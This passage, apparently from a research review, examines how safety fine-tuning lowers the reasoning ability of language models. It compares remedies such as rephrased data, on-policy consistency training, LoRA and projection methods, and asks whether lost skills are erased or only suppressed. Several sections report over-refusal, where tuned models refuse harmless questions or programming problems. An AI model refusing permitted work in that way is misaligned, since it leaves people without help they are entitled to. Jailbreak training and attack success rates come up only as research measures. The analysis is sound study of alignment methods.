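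| Benchmark | Gain from reasoning training | Share lost after DirectRefusal | Share lost after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 26.4 | 162% | 16% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 114% | 43% |
| GPQA | 18.2 | 127% | 39% |

After DirectRefusal, MATH-500 lost the most points, followed by AIME and then GPQA, which is the same order as their gains. This is weak evidence, since three tests would match a given order by chance one time in six. Each loss was more than 100% of the gain, so the model scored lower on all three tests than it had before the gains. After SafeChain, MATH-500 lost the least even though it had gained the most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if skills learned late were the most easily lost.

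Late acquisition could still explain the result, because Qwen-32B-instruct had itself been through post-training. Its pretrained version might have scored even lower, and a model reverting toward that version would fall below the instruct model's scores. Huang and colleagues didn't test the pretrained version, so their results can't rule this out.

In Xie and colleagues' repeat of the experiment, s1.1-32B's GSM8K score fell 36 points, which is harder to explain as the loss of a skill learned late. A strong 32-billion-parameter instruct model could presumably solve nearly all of GSM8K before reasoning training, so that training had added little that could be undone. The thin-margins explanation doesn't account for the fall any better if strength is measured by the parent model's score, which was close to the maximum.

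Sheikh's findings suggest why the s1.1 models were so fragile. The s1 recipe goes over its 1,000 worked solutions five times, and the LIMO recipe repeats an even smaller set 15 times, while DeepSeek trained its distilled models on hundreds of thousands of examples. If repetition weakens reasoning as Sheikh describes, it could help explain why training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's MATH-500 score so much more than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's.

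Huang and colleagues' GPQA results partly fit this idea. After SafeChain, LIMO32B's score fell most, s1.1-32B's slightly less and the distilled DeepSeek model's very little, which is the order expected from repetition. After DirectRefusal, however, LIMO32B lost slightly less than the DeepSeek model. The parent models also differed in whose solutions they had learned from. Sheikh used LoRA on a smaller model instead of repeating the full s1 or LIMO training.

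On this evidence, difficulty is the weakest of the three explanations. Late acquisition fits the news-article results best, especially the rise in Qwen3-8B's BBH score, but it doesn't explain the results from the drilled models and fits the safety results poorly. The drilled models support a version of the thin-margins explanation in which a skill's strength depends on how the model learned it and can't be inferred from its score. The fact-survival results are too imprecise to favour either hypothesis, and the artificial-language results are weak evidence against the idea that mastering a skill protects it. The question is still open for safety fine-tuning itself, because Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues tested only a few parent models, most of them trained on small sets of repeated solutions.

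## What in safety training causes the loss, and what reduces it?

Huang and colleagues' parent model lost 4 points on MATH-500 after training on SafeChain and 43 after training on DirectRefusal. The model and the test were the same both times, so the difference must come from the safety training. Proposed remedies can also help identify the cause. If changing one feature of the training shrinks the loss, that feature was probably part of the cause, but few experiments with these remedies change only one feature.

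### Training a model not to reason

Every DirectRefusal example has the same six-word reasoning trace. Five passes over 1,000 examples train the model 5,000 times to open a trace, write that sentence and close the trace. No example shows a prompt that calls for more reasoning. The simplest way for the model to fit this data is to make the short trace and the refusal more likely after every prompt, including a maths problem. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained on the same dataset and report that the resulting model would often refuse programming problems unless the test software began the response.

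A data error gives more direct evidence that training on examples without reasoning traces damages a model. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on its own responses to exam questions. Some responses had run out of tokens before reaching an answer, and the data software stored these with no reasoning trace. The model learned from these examples to skip its reasoning, and its performance collapsed. Removing them cut the dataset from 14,222 examples to 12,266, so about one faulty example in seven was enough to cause the collapse. The paper gives no scores for the collapsed model.

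However, missing or very short traces can't be the whole cause. After the clean-up, SFT still lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points on each of three benchmarks. In Xie and colleagues' study, R1-ACT has proper reasoning traces, in which the model restates the problem, judges whether it is harmful and decides how to respond. Yet it lowered s1.1-7B's average over four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 21.1%, almost as far as DirectRefusal did (18.5%).

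Over-refusal doesn't explain the R1-ACT result either. Unlike DirectRefusal, R1-ACT includes harmless requests, and the model trained on it still answered 81% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions. The model trained on STAR-1 answered only 49% of them but kept far more of its reasoning ability, with an average reasoning score of 40.7%.

### Text the model would not have written

SFT changes a model more when the target text is unlike its own. Suppose the model gives the next token of the target a probability p. Training then raises that token's score by an amount proportional to

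1 − p

When the model already gives a training token a 95% probability, the gradient on that token's logit has a size of 0.05. At 1%, the size is 0.99, about 20 times as large. Text the model didn't write contains more of these improbable tokens. Many of them differ from the model's own choice only in style, so much of the training changes the model in ways unrelated to safety.

If the targets are fresh samples from the model itself, given the same prompt, the pushes cancel out on average. In symbols, with π(y) as the probability of response y,

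Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

Training a model on its own outputs doesn't change it, apart from noise. Safety training has to change some behavior, but the closer its target responses are to what the model would have written, the less it should change anything else.

Xie and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call distribution-grounded refinement. They ask the model to rewrite each reasoning trace in a safety dataset in its own words, then do the same for the final response. They keep the original if the new version exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains phrases in which the model comments on the task instead of doing it. They then train the model on the rewritten dataset with the same settings as before.

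| Safety data | Reasoning average, original data | Reasoning average, rephrased data | Share of the loss recovered | Safe responses, original → rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% → 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% → 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% → 98.1% |

The parent model averaged 57.8% on reasoning and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful prompts. Rephrasing therefore kept nearly all the safety gain and, for two datasets, recovered most of the lost reasoning performance.

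Repetition looks like a larger cause of the loss than foreign wording. Rephrasing makes the wording less foreign, but it also replaces one sentence repeated 1,000 times with 1,000 different traces, many of them probably longer, so these results don't show that foreign wording was the main problem. The benefit was largest for DirectRefusal, whose traces are identical, and smaller for R1-ACT, whose traces follow a fixed three-step plan. STAR-1's traces are long and specific to each request, but another model wrote them, so rephrasing should have helped a good deal if foreign style were the main cause. The gain was 3.4 points. A larger role for repetition would also fit Sheikh's finding that models trained repeatedly on the same few texts became fragile.

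Rephrasing the training data also removed most of the unexpectedly large loss on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on the original DirectRefusal, its GSM8K score fell by 36 points, more than its score on any harder test. With the rephrased data, GSM8K fell by 5.8 points, MATH-500 by 7.6 and GPQA by 13.1. AIME fell by two problems in both cases. The form of the data, rather than any special fragility of arithmetic in this model, therefore caused most of the GSM8K loss. The remaining losses look much more like the common account, in which harder reasoning falls more.

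Xie and colleagues also found that s1.1-7B's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples. When they fixed the total at 600 examples and raised the rephrased share from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments appear to include a condition with 600 original examples, but the accuracies reported for it differ by 12.6 points, so small differences between settings may be noise.

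In both experiments, accuracy was higher when the tuned model's solutions to MATH-500 problems were more similar to the parent's. Xie and colleagues take this as support for their explanation. But a model that has stopped solving problems will write different solutions whatever the reason, so the correlation is weak evidence about cause. A better test would be to measure how improbable each safety dataset is for the parent before training, and check whether that predicts the loss.

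### Training on the model's current responses

Han and colleagues' results suggest that training a model on its own text can still cause losses. They compared two forms of consistency training. In the SFT form, which Irpan and colleagues also used, the target for each manipulated prompt is the parent's answer to the plain one. These runs produced the largest losses in Han and colleagues' study, even though the parent wrote every target.

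Their alternative, on-policy consistency training, starts with two copies of the parent. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen, and the other, the student, is trained. A training step goes as follows:

1. The student receives a manipulated prompt x̃, such as an exam question with "THE ANSWER IS C" added, and writes a response y.
2. The teacher receives the plain prompt x. It writes nothing, but computes how probable each token of the student's response would have been after the plain prompt.
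3. For each token, the method compares the two probabilities:

   δₜ = ln π_student(yₜ | earlier tokens, x̃) − ln π_teacher(yₜ | earlier tokens, x)

4. The update makes tokens with a positive δ less likely and tokens with a negative δ more likely.
5. The student writes new responses for the next step, so the training always works on what it currently does.

Suppose a jailbreak makes the student give "Sure" a 60% probability as its first word, while the teacher, given the harmful request without the jailbreak, gives it only 1%. Then δ is ln 60, or about 4.1, and the update strongly lowers the probability of that token. If both copies give a token 90%, δ is zero and nothing changes. Averaged over the student's responses, δ is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher.

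With this objective, the average update is zero once the student responds to manipulated prompts as the teacher does to plain ones. SFT on a single stored response, by contrast, keeps raising that response's probability towards 100%, far beyond what the parent would have given it. In the jailbreak runs, Han and colleagues stored one response per prompt and went over the set five to nine times.

They trained models to avoid sycophancy, resist jailbreaks, and mention safety facts that users had not asked about, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for a toddler. For that last task, only the teacher's instructions include the fact. After on-policy sycophancy training, gpt-oss-20b scored within about 7 points of its parent model on all three capability benchmarks, whereas SFT had lowered its scores by 15 to 35 points. The table shows the results of jailbreak training.

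| Parent model | Training | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SFT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | On-policy | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | On-policy | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
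| gpt-oss-20b | SFT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | On-policy | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

After SFT, gpt-oss-20b answered only seven of 198 GPQA questions correctly. Guessing would have got about 50 right, so the model must usually have given no answer that the scoring could accept. Han and colleagues also report that it refused harmless requests much more often than its on-policy counterpart.

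The phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title fits gpt-oss-20b much better than Qwen3-8B. On-policy training lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, leaving its MATH-500 score less than two points above the SFT version's. IFEval scores fell by 8 to 16 points in all three models.

The table also doesn't compare the two forms of jailbreak training on equal terms. SFT used ten times the learning rate in all three models. If each batch gave one update, gpt-oss-20b received about 112 updates with SFT and 16 with the on-policy method. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a crude measure of how far training could move a model, and by that measure SFT could move gpt-oss-20b about 70 times as far.

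Qwen3-4B-Instruct gives the fairest comparison between SFT and the on-policy method. Its on-policy run used a tenth of the learning rate but about seven times as many updates, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was similar in both runs. Its IFEval score fell 39 points after SFT and 16 after on-policy training. This is decent evidence that training on the model's current responses helps, but the benefit is much smaller than one would infer from gpt-oss-20b's scores.

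The lighter training still made the models safer. Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each tuned model, and it succeeded on at most 1.2% of held-out harmful requests after on-policy training, compared with up to 16.9% after SFT. It is unknown whether SFT with a tenth of the learning rate would also have protected gpt-oss-20b, and how much ability the model would have lost. Han and colleagues also caution that they compared their method only with SFT, not with RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with verifiable safety rewards.

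### Changing fewer directions in the weights

Other remedies leave the data alone and restrict how training may change the weights. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix W. Full fine-tuning can alter every entry of W, whereas LoRA freezes W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here r is the rank, the number of separate directions that the change can use, and α is a constant that sets its strength. With rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the layer's output for an input x becomes

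W′x = Wx + α b (a · x)

The update adds b to the output, scaled by how much of x lies along a. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, the update takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's activations can largely control whether it refuses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman reasoned that a rank-1 update should therefore be enough to teach refusal, and that full fine-tuning makes many unnecessary changes. When they fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on DirectRefusal, the changes in most layers were spread over the equivalent of 40 to 100 equally strong directions.

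They then trained three distilled DeepSeek models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal with rank-1 LoRA. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and kept most of their reasoning. Scores dropped slightly for the 8B model on AIME and for the 14B model on programming, and rose a little for the 7B model. Raising the rank did not improve the balance between safety and reasoning. Updating only the middle third of the layers worked nearly as well as updating all layers, while updating only early or late layers worked worse.

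Both methods used the same data, so this is strong evidence that unnecessary weight changes cause much of the loss. It also shows that training on even DirectRefusal's repetitive traces need not destroy reasoning. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested a checkpoint after every pass through the data and judged LoRA largely by the checkpoints with the best combinations of safety and reasoning scores. A developer who had to stop training without seeing the test results might end up with a worse model.

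Their theory explains when LoRA should work, using a simplified linear model with an old task and a new one. Full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly and loses the old one entirely. With LoRA, the loss on the old task is at most about

C × (r − r_new) / D

where C is the loss from having no skill at the task, r_new is the rank that the new task needs, and D measures how many directions the old task is spread over. If r is one higher than necessary, a task spread over the equivalent of 1.2 directions could lose up to 83% of C, and one spread over 118.5 less than 1%.

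This bound implies that simple skills, which are concentrated in a few directions, should be the most vulnerable to safety training, contrary to the common account. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning traces, and measured reading comprehension and commonsense. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and ability. This result agrees with the theory, but they did not measure how many directions reasoning or reading takes up, and the small model differed from the others in many other ways.

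### Why LoRA didn't protect gpt-oss-20b

Han and colleagues trained all their models with LoRA, including gpt-oss-20b, which fell to single digits. Starting from a small or non-reasoning model can't explain that drop, because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model larger than any in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's study. Han and colleagues' training wasn't heavier either, since both studies used a learning rate of 0.00005 and Xue and Mirzasoleiman made ten passes over a larger dataset.

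One study used rank 32 and the other rank 1, and the theory predicts more damage at higher ranks. But the difference in rank seems unlikely to explain an 84-point fall on MATH-500, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman's own runs at higher ranks were only somewhat worse.

The harmful prompts are a more plausible cause. DirectRefusal consists of plain harmful requests, which look quite unlike ordinary questions, while Han and colleagues' jailbreaks are disguised as ordinary requests, such as help with a scene for a film festival. A model that learns to refuse those by SFT may learn to refuse almost anything. In the rank-1 formula, the direction a would have to respond to features that harmless prompts also have. Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks from their study, so their result doesn't cover this case. Neither study separates the effects of prompts, rank and parent model.

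Low rank also doesn't limit the size of an update. If b is long enough, a single direction can disrupt every response for which a · x isn't close to zero. And a very small update can preserve reasoning because the model has learned nothing. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal with QLoRA, its reasoning average was 58.0%, within noise of its average before training. But the model was as unsafe as before, and its score was identical to the parent's on five of eight tests. With rephrased data and the same settings, the model gave safe responses to 98.7% of harmful prompts and still averaged 59.2% on reasoning. Of all the combinations tested on that model, this one came closest to removing the safety tax.

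### Protecting particular directions

LoRA limits the number of directions that change without choosing which ones. Projection methods choose them. Let g be the gradient of the safety objective, the direction in which training would normally move the weights. Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length one that together cover the changes affecting general ability. The protected update is

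g′ = g − UUᵀg

which removes from g everything that lies in the protected subspace. If a small step along g′ has length η, a capability whose gradient c lies in that subspace changes by η(c · g′) = 0. In two dimensions, if g = (3, 4) and the first axis is protected, g′ = (0, 4). The step then makes 16/25, or 64%, of the safety progress it would have made.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses this method, orthogonal gradient projection, and estimates the protected directions from gradients on general tasks. Its tuned model scored 64.0% on IFEval, compared with 51.9% after the standard method. This suggests that interference between safety updates and general ability caused at least 12 points of the standard method's loss. Determining whether projection prevented the whole loss would require comparing the tuned model with its parent.

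A related method protects a layer's outputs. If the columns of K are the inputs that a layer receives on general tasks, and an update ΔW satisfies ΔW K = 0, then

(W + ΔW)K = WK

and the layer treats those inputs exactly as before. Updates with this property form a null space. Varied text has at least a small component in nearly every direction, so in practice a method must ignore the smallest components or it would have no room to train.

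Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, combine this constraint with reinforcement learning. They claim state-of-the-art safety with no loss of accuracy on maths, programming and instruction-following. Young, however, describes their results as losses below 1% on most benchmarks and up to 2.67% on maths and programming. These losses are small, but they are largest in the skills that the common account predicts will suffer most.

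The losses may be this small partly because the model soon stops learning from the constrained training. Niu and colleagues report almost the same performance with 40% of the safety data as with all of it, and say that the reward stayed near zero after that point, which suggests little room for further improvement. This makes the training efficient, as they point out, but it also gives the model less opportunity to forget.

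Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried a version of the same idea on their LoRA updates. After training, they removed the part of each update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. Safety fell, so they made the remaining update up to 25% larger to restore it. The best result beat ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA, but was slightly better on one of two programming tests and slightly worse on the other. Penalising overlap during training made no significant difference. The strongest directions in the weights may not be the ones that reasoning depends on.

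### What the geometry can and can't explain

Young's geometric account describes the best result that any of these methods could achieve. Suppose training can move the model's activations by a total distance B, and τ is the share of the safety direction, squared, that lies in the subspace of capabilities. Then the greatest safety gain with no change in any capability is

B√(1 − τ)

With τ = 0.1, a model can make 95% of the possible safety gain for free, and with τ = 0.5, 71%. Going further has a cost. For a single capability at an angle α to safety, the best safety gain ΔS for a capability change ΔC is

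ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The curve is part of an ellipse. At α = 90°, safety and capability are independent near the starting point. In this formula, capability rises with safety when cos α is positive and falls as safety rises when cos α is negative. Young's tax rate is the square of the cosine, which discards the sign, so a high rate alone doesn't show that safety training will lower a score.

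Young also derives how the overlap should change with model size. Small models have too few dimensions to keep unrelated features apart, so some features share directions. This accidental overlap should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, while overlap that comes from the tasks themselves should remain. Young expects the overlap to be accidental for arithmetic and translation, but to come from the task for persuasive writing and chemistry, where the same skill serves both harmless and harmful ends. If so, arithmetic losses should fade in larger models, however hard the problems are.

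An easy way to test the main prediction would be to measure the angle between safety and each capability in the parent model, rank the capabilities by tax rate, then run the safety training and check whether the losses follow the same order. Young reports no such experiment.

Even if the prediction held for small changes, the geometry would leave much of what the remedies have shown unexplained. When Xie and colleagues kept the parent model fixed and changed only the wording of the refusals, the average loss fell from 39 points to 9, although the angles in the parent were the same in both runs. The formula gives the smallest possible loss, and ordinary SFT evidently causes far more. Young also limits the theory to small changes, so it doesn't cover collapses like gpt-oss-20b's.

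### Staying close to the parent

Reinforcement learning for safety often includes a penalty for moving away from the parent. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ parent)

where a larger β keeps the two models closer. In Young's account, the penalty sets the distance B, since for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. It limits how far training can go in any direction, but doesn't steer it away from reasoning in particular.

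The penalty's effect depends on which prompts it covers. If training computes it only on harmful requests, it restrains the model's refusals but not its behaviour on maths problems. On a jailbreak that works against the parent, it also pulls the tuned model back towards the harmful answer. Han and colleagues avoid that conflict by giving the teacher the plain request. Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers penalise changes on ordinary conversations instead, which may be one reason their MMLU and GSM8K scores held so well.

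A small divergence does not guarantee a small loss in benchmark scores, and the two were only loosely related in Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments with documents. A score can collapse when training changes the probabilities of a few tokens, such as those that determine whether the model starts reasoning, while the average divergence per token stays low.

Developers can also undo part of the change after training by averaging the weights of the tuned model and its parent. Lin and colleagues found that, of the methods they tried for RLHF, this gave the best balance between reward and retained ability. Young argues that averaging can be improved because it shrinks useful and harmful changes by the same proportion. Lin and colleagues' better version partly addresses this by using different proportions in different layers.

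### Mixing in other data

General examples in the safety data help a model keep its other skills, but mainly the skills those examples exercise. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten harmful examples from R1-ACT, it answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless questions. After training on the full set of 959 examples, which includes harmless requests, it answered 81%. The harmless requests taught the model when not to refuse, but they included no mathematics practice, and its MATH-500 score still fell sharply after training on the full set.

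The ten-example runs also suggest that most safety datasets are larger than plain refusals require. Ten examples from STAR-1 raised the share of safe responses from 38% to 98%, as high as 1,000 examples did. Xie and colleagues infer that the parent model could already recognize harmful requests and needed only a little training to refuse them. They don't report reasoning scores for these runs, and over-refusal was worse with ten STAR-1 examples than with 1,000, so a smaller dataset doesn't necessarily have fewer side effects.

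Sun and colleagues choose prompts that are moderately difficult for the model for the mixed data in SAVeR². Researchers usually do this because many reinforcement-learning methods learn by comparing several responses to the same prompt. If a model succeeds 99% of the time, eight responses will all succeed in 92% of cases, leaving no difference to learn from. At a success rate of 50%, all eight succeed or all eight fail less than 1% of the time. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore take up training time but teach the model little.

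Selecting prompts this way also excludes problems that the model nearly always solves, so the mixture might not correct a slow decline on them until they had become moderately difficult. Because SAVeR² combines selection, mixing and gradient projection, we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. Niu and colleagues say that their null-space method doesn't need much general data, so it would use fewer resources, but it still needs some general examples to work out what to protect.

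### What each claim of "no loss" rests on

| Method | Capability tests | Loss on those tests |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy consistency training (Han and colleagues) | GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, IFEval | Up to 22 points (Qwen3-8B on MATH-500) |
| Rank-1 LoRA (Xue and Mirzasoleiman) | AIME 2024, GPQA, and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP | Slight drops for the 8B model on AIME and the 14B model on programming |
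| Null-space optimisation (Niu and colleagues) | Maths, programming and instruction-following, among others | Up to 2.67%, according to Young |
| Rephrased data, full fine-tuning (Xie and colleagues) | GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro; AIME 2024 for the 32B model | Up to 22 points (s1.1-7B on MATH-500 after R1-ACT) |
| SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues) | MMLU, MATH-500, AIME 2024, HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and others | 6 points for the 7B model on LiveCodeBench |

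Xie and colleagues claim only to reduce the tax, while the others claim minimal loss or none. No two studies used the same set of tests, so the table can't rank the methods. Han and colleagues didn't test programming, long documents or conversation. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test their reasoning models on IFEval or general knowledge.

Those gaps can hide a large loss. After jailbreak training by SFT, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored within two points of its parent on both GPQA and MATH-500 but lost 39 points on IFEval. A study that tested only science and maths would have found no safety tax in that run.

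## Is the lost ability erased or only no longer used?

When a safety-tuned model solves fewer maths problems, it may have lost the ability, or it may still have it but not use it because it refuses, skips its reasoning or stops partway. The benchmark score can be the same in both cases. A prompt or a few minutes of training might restore an unused ability, but a developer would have to teach an erased one again.

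A score far below random guessing, such as gpt-oss-20b's on GPQA after jailbreak training, suggests that the model often failed to answer, regardless of what it still knew. When a score is above that level, researchers need other tests to tell whether the model lost the ability or only stopped using it.

### How to look for a missing skill

One test is to briefly retrain the tuned model on the lost task and compare its progress with that of a model that never had the skill. If the tuned model learns much faster, some of the skill probably survived. Without the comparison, fast relearning is weak evidence that the skill survived, because any model learns an easy skill quickly.

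Researchers can also record the model's internal activations and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the right answer from them. A linear probe gives each possible answer k the score

wₖ · h + bₖ

where h is the list of activations and wₖ and bₖ are learned from labelled examples. It then picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, though the model may not be able to use it. The probe may also have learned part of the task from its own examples, so this test needs a comparison model too.

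The third test is to supply what the model leaves out, such as the opening of a reasoning trace or an instruction to work step by step. If the score recovers, the skill was still there, since the weights haven't changed. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because a different prompt might have worked.

### Early studies found that skills survived

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose skills they had chosen. In one experiment, they took a model that had learned to count the letter *a* in a string and fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the training data, *b* always appeared once more than *a*, so the model could go on counting *a* and add one. Its accuracy at reporting the number of *a*s collapsed, but removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the skill back. They call such a thin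 addition on top of an intact skill a "wrapper".

They also trained small models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. Under the protocol that suppressed twists most, 12% of stories still had one, the same share as for a comparison model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the comparison model, which had caught up after 3,000 steps. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. The training loss is firmer evidence because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

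A year later, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to remove skills from Llama 2 7B, a full-sized language model. Using 21 tasks with two possible answers, they trained the model first on correct answers and then on random ones. Accuracy on new questions fell close to the 50% expected from guessing on some tasks but barely moved on others. Linear probes still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

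Contrary to the common explanation, the difficulty of a task didn't predict how much of it the model forgot. The model's confidence weakly predicted forgetting for whole tasks but didn't predict it for individual questions. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions accurately but became worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning can therefore harm an unrelated task more than the one it targets.

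### Behaviour changes long before representations do

Those studies left open how long a suppressed skill survives if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed the process from start to finish in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar.

A sentence in this grammar starts as one symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each level has 24 symbols, and each symbol can expand into any of six equivalent pairs. No two symbols share a pair, so every sentence can be parsed in only one way. After pretraining, Luo and colleagues deleted three of each symbol's six expansions and fine-tuned the model on sentences that used only the remaining ones. This fine-tuning introduced no new expansions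 and didn't explicitly penalise the deleted ones.

One experiment measured separately whether the model still used the deleted rules in its writing and whether it still understood them. The test of understanding replaced an expansion in the model's input with an equivalent one from the deleted rules, then compared the model's activations on the two inputs. If the model still treats the two expansions as equivalent, the similarity between the activations is close to 1.

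At first, about half the rules in the model's own sentences were ones the researchers had deleted, but this share soon fell almost to zero. The similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, and the model could still use text written with deleted rules to predict what came next. Much later, both the similarity and this ability declined.

The two changes have different causes. While the model is adapting its output, successive updates push the weights in a consistent direction, so after t steps at learning rate η they have moved a distance proportional to ηt. Once the output has adapted, the remaining updates are mostly noise. Like a random walk, they carry the weights a distance proportional to only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore

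steps to suppress behaviour ∝ 1/η

steps to lose representations ∝ 1/η²

Cutting the learning rate to a third should make suppression take three times as long and the loss of representations nine times as long. Results at three learning rates matched this prediction.

Luo and colleagues also changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. Suppression levelled off, but the representations still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression wasn't causing the decay. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay of the representations. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, could speed it up. Neither changed how quickly the behaviour disappeared.

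To test whether the model could recover the lost ability, the researchers retrained it on the full grammar from many points during fine-tuning and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of those it used. Relearning took longer after longer fine-tuning. After suppression but before the slow decay, the model relearned the upper three levels of the grammar much faster than a new model learned them. After the longest fine-tuning, it relearned only the top level faster than a new model did. These relearning times come from a single run.

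However, slow relearning doesn't prove that a skill is gone. Relearning began to slow while probes still showed intact representations, because continued fine-tuning had made the deleted rules steadily less probable and retraining had more to reverse. The bottom level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, since a new model learns it in very few steps.

Prompting failed to restore the model's use of deleted rules, even though its knowledge of them was intact. When Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sentence containing those rules, it completed the sentence almost entirely with the remaining rules. The completion usually fitted the first half, so the model could still process the deleted rules.

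The same pattern appeared in a small model trained on documents that switched at random between English and French. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on English alone, French disappeared from its output well before step 100, but its representations of French began to decay only after about step 100. Retraining from step 100 restored French almost immediately, while from about step 1,000 onwards it took nearly as long as teaching French to a model that had only ever seen English. The evidence from larger models is weaker. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen programming models on a single formatting style, the change in output and the decay of representations happened at different times only in some cases.

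### When reasoning stops or breaks off

After fine-tuning, reasoning models may stop using their ability to reason. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry answers that contained explanations but no reasoning traces. They either left the trace out or included an empty one. They then tested the models on 256 GSM8K problems and checked whether each response contained a valid trace, meaning a complete, non-empty one. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

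| Model | Trace in training data | GSM8K accuracy | Responses with a valid trace | Accuracy of those responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Empty | 95.3 → 79.5 | 98.4 → 60.2 | 96.8 → 98.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Left out | 96.5 → 41.4 | 99.6 → 44.9 | 96.9 → 92.2 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Left out | 85.9 → 69.9 | 93.8 → 58.6 | 89.2 → 76.0 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Empty | 85.9 → 70.1 | 93.8 → 100 | 89.2 → 70.1 |
| Nemotron-7B | Left out | 94.5 → 92.4 | 100 → 99.4 | 94.5 → 92.5 |

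Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B seem to have kept their arithmetic ability. They wrote valid traces far less often, but when they did, they were nearly always right. The Llama model with empty traces, however, wrote a valid trace every time and still lost 16 points, so its reasoning itself had become less accurate.

The damage in the first two models came mostly from reasoning traces that broke off. About 18% of Qwen3-8B's responses ended partway through a trace without a usable answer, enough to account for its 16-point fall. Another 22% had an empty trace, and judging by the published rates, well over 90% of those were correct. But GSM8K is easy for this model, and skipping the trace would probably lower scores more on competition maths. In Olmo-3-7B, 55% of responses broke off, nearly all of them long before the length limit.

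These results are only indirect evidence that the skill survived. Twist and colleagues measured accuracy on problems where the model still wrote a valid reasoning trace, and those may have been the easier ones. A direct test, which they didn't run, would supply the missing reasoning by starting or completing a trace on the problems the model failed. Starting one might not be enough, since Olmo-3-7B's prompt format already opens the trace and the model still broke off.

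Changing the training prevented much of the drop in accuracy in some models. When Twist and colleagues excluded the empty reasoning trace from the training loss, so that models were no longer trained to skip their reasoning, Qwen3-8B kept an accuracy of 96.5%, but Olmo-3-7B still fell to 64.8%.

### Short and long safety training

If safety fine-tuning has the same effects as the training in Luo and colleagues' experiments, a short run should mostly change how a model behaves and leave its mathematical ability recoverable. A long run, or one at a high learning rate, should start to damage the ability itself. Huang and colleagues' refusal training took only ten minutes, so suppression is the more likely explanation for much of the loss they found. But neither 100 nor 1,000 steps is a general threshold, because the timing depends on the model and the learning rate.

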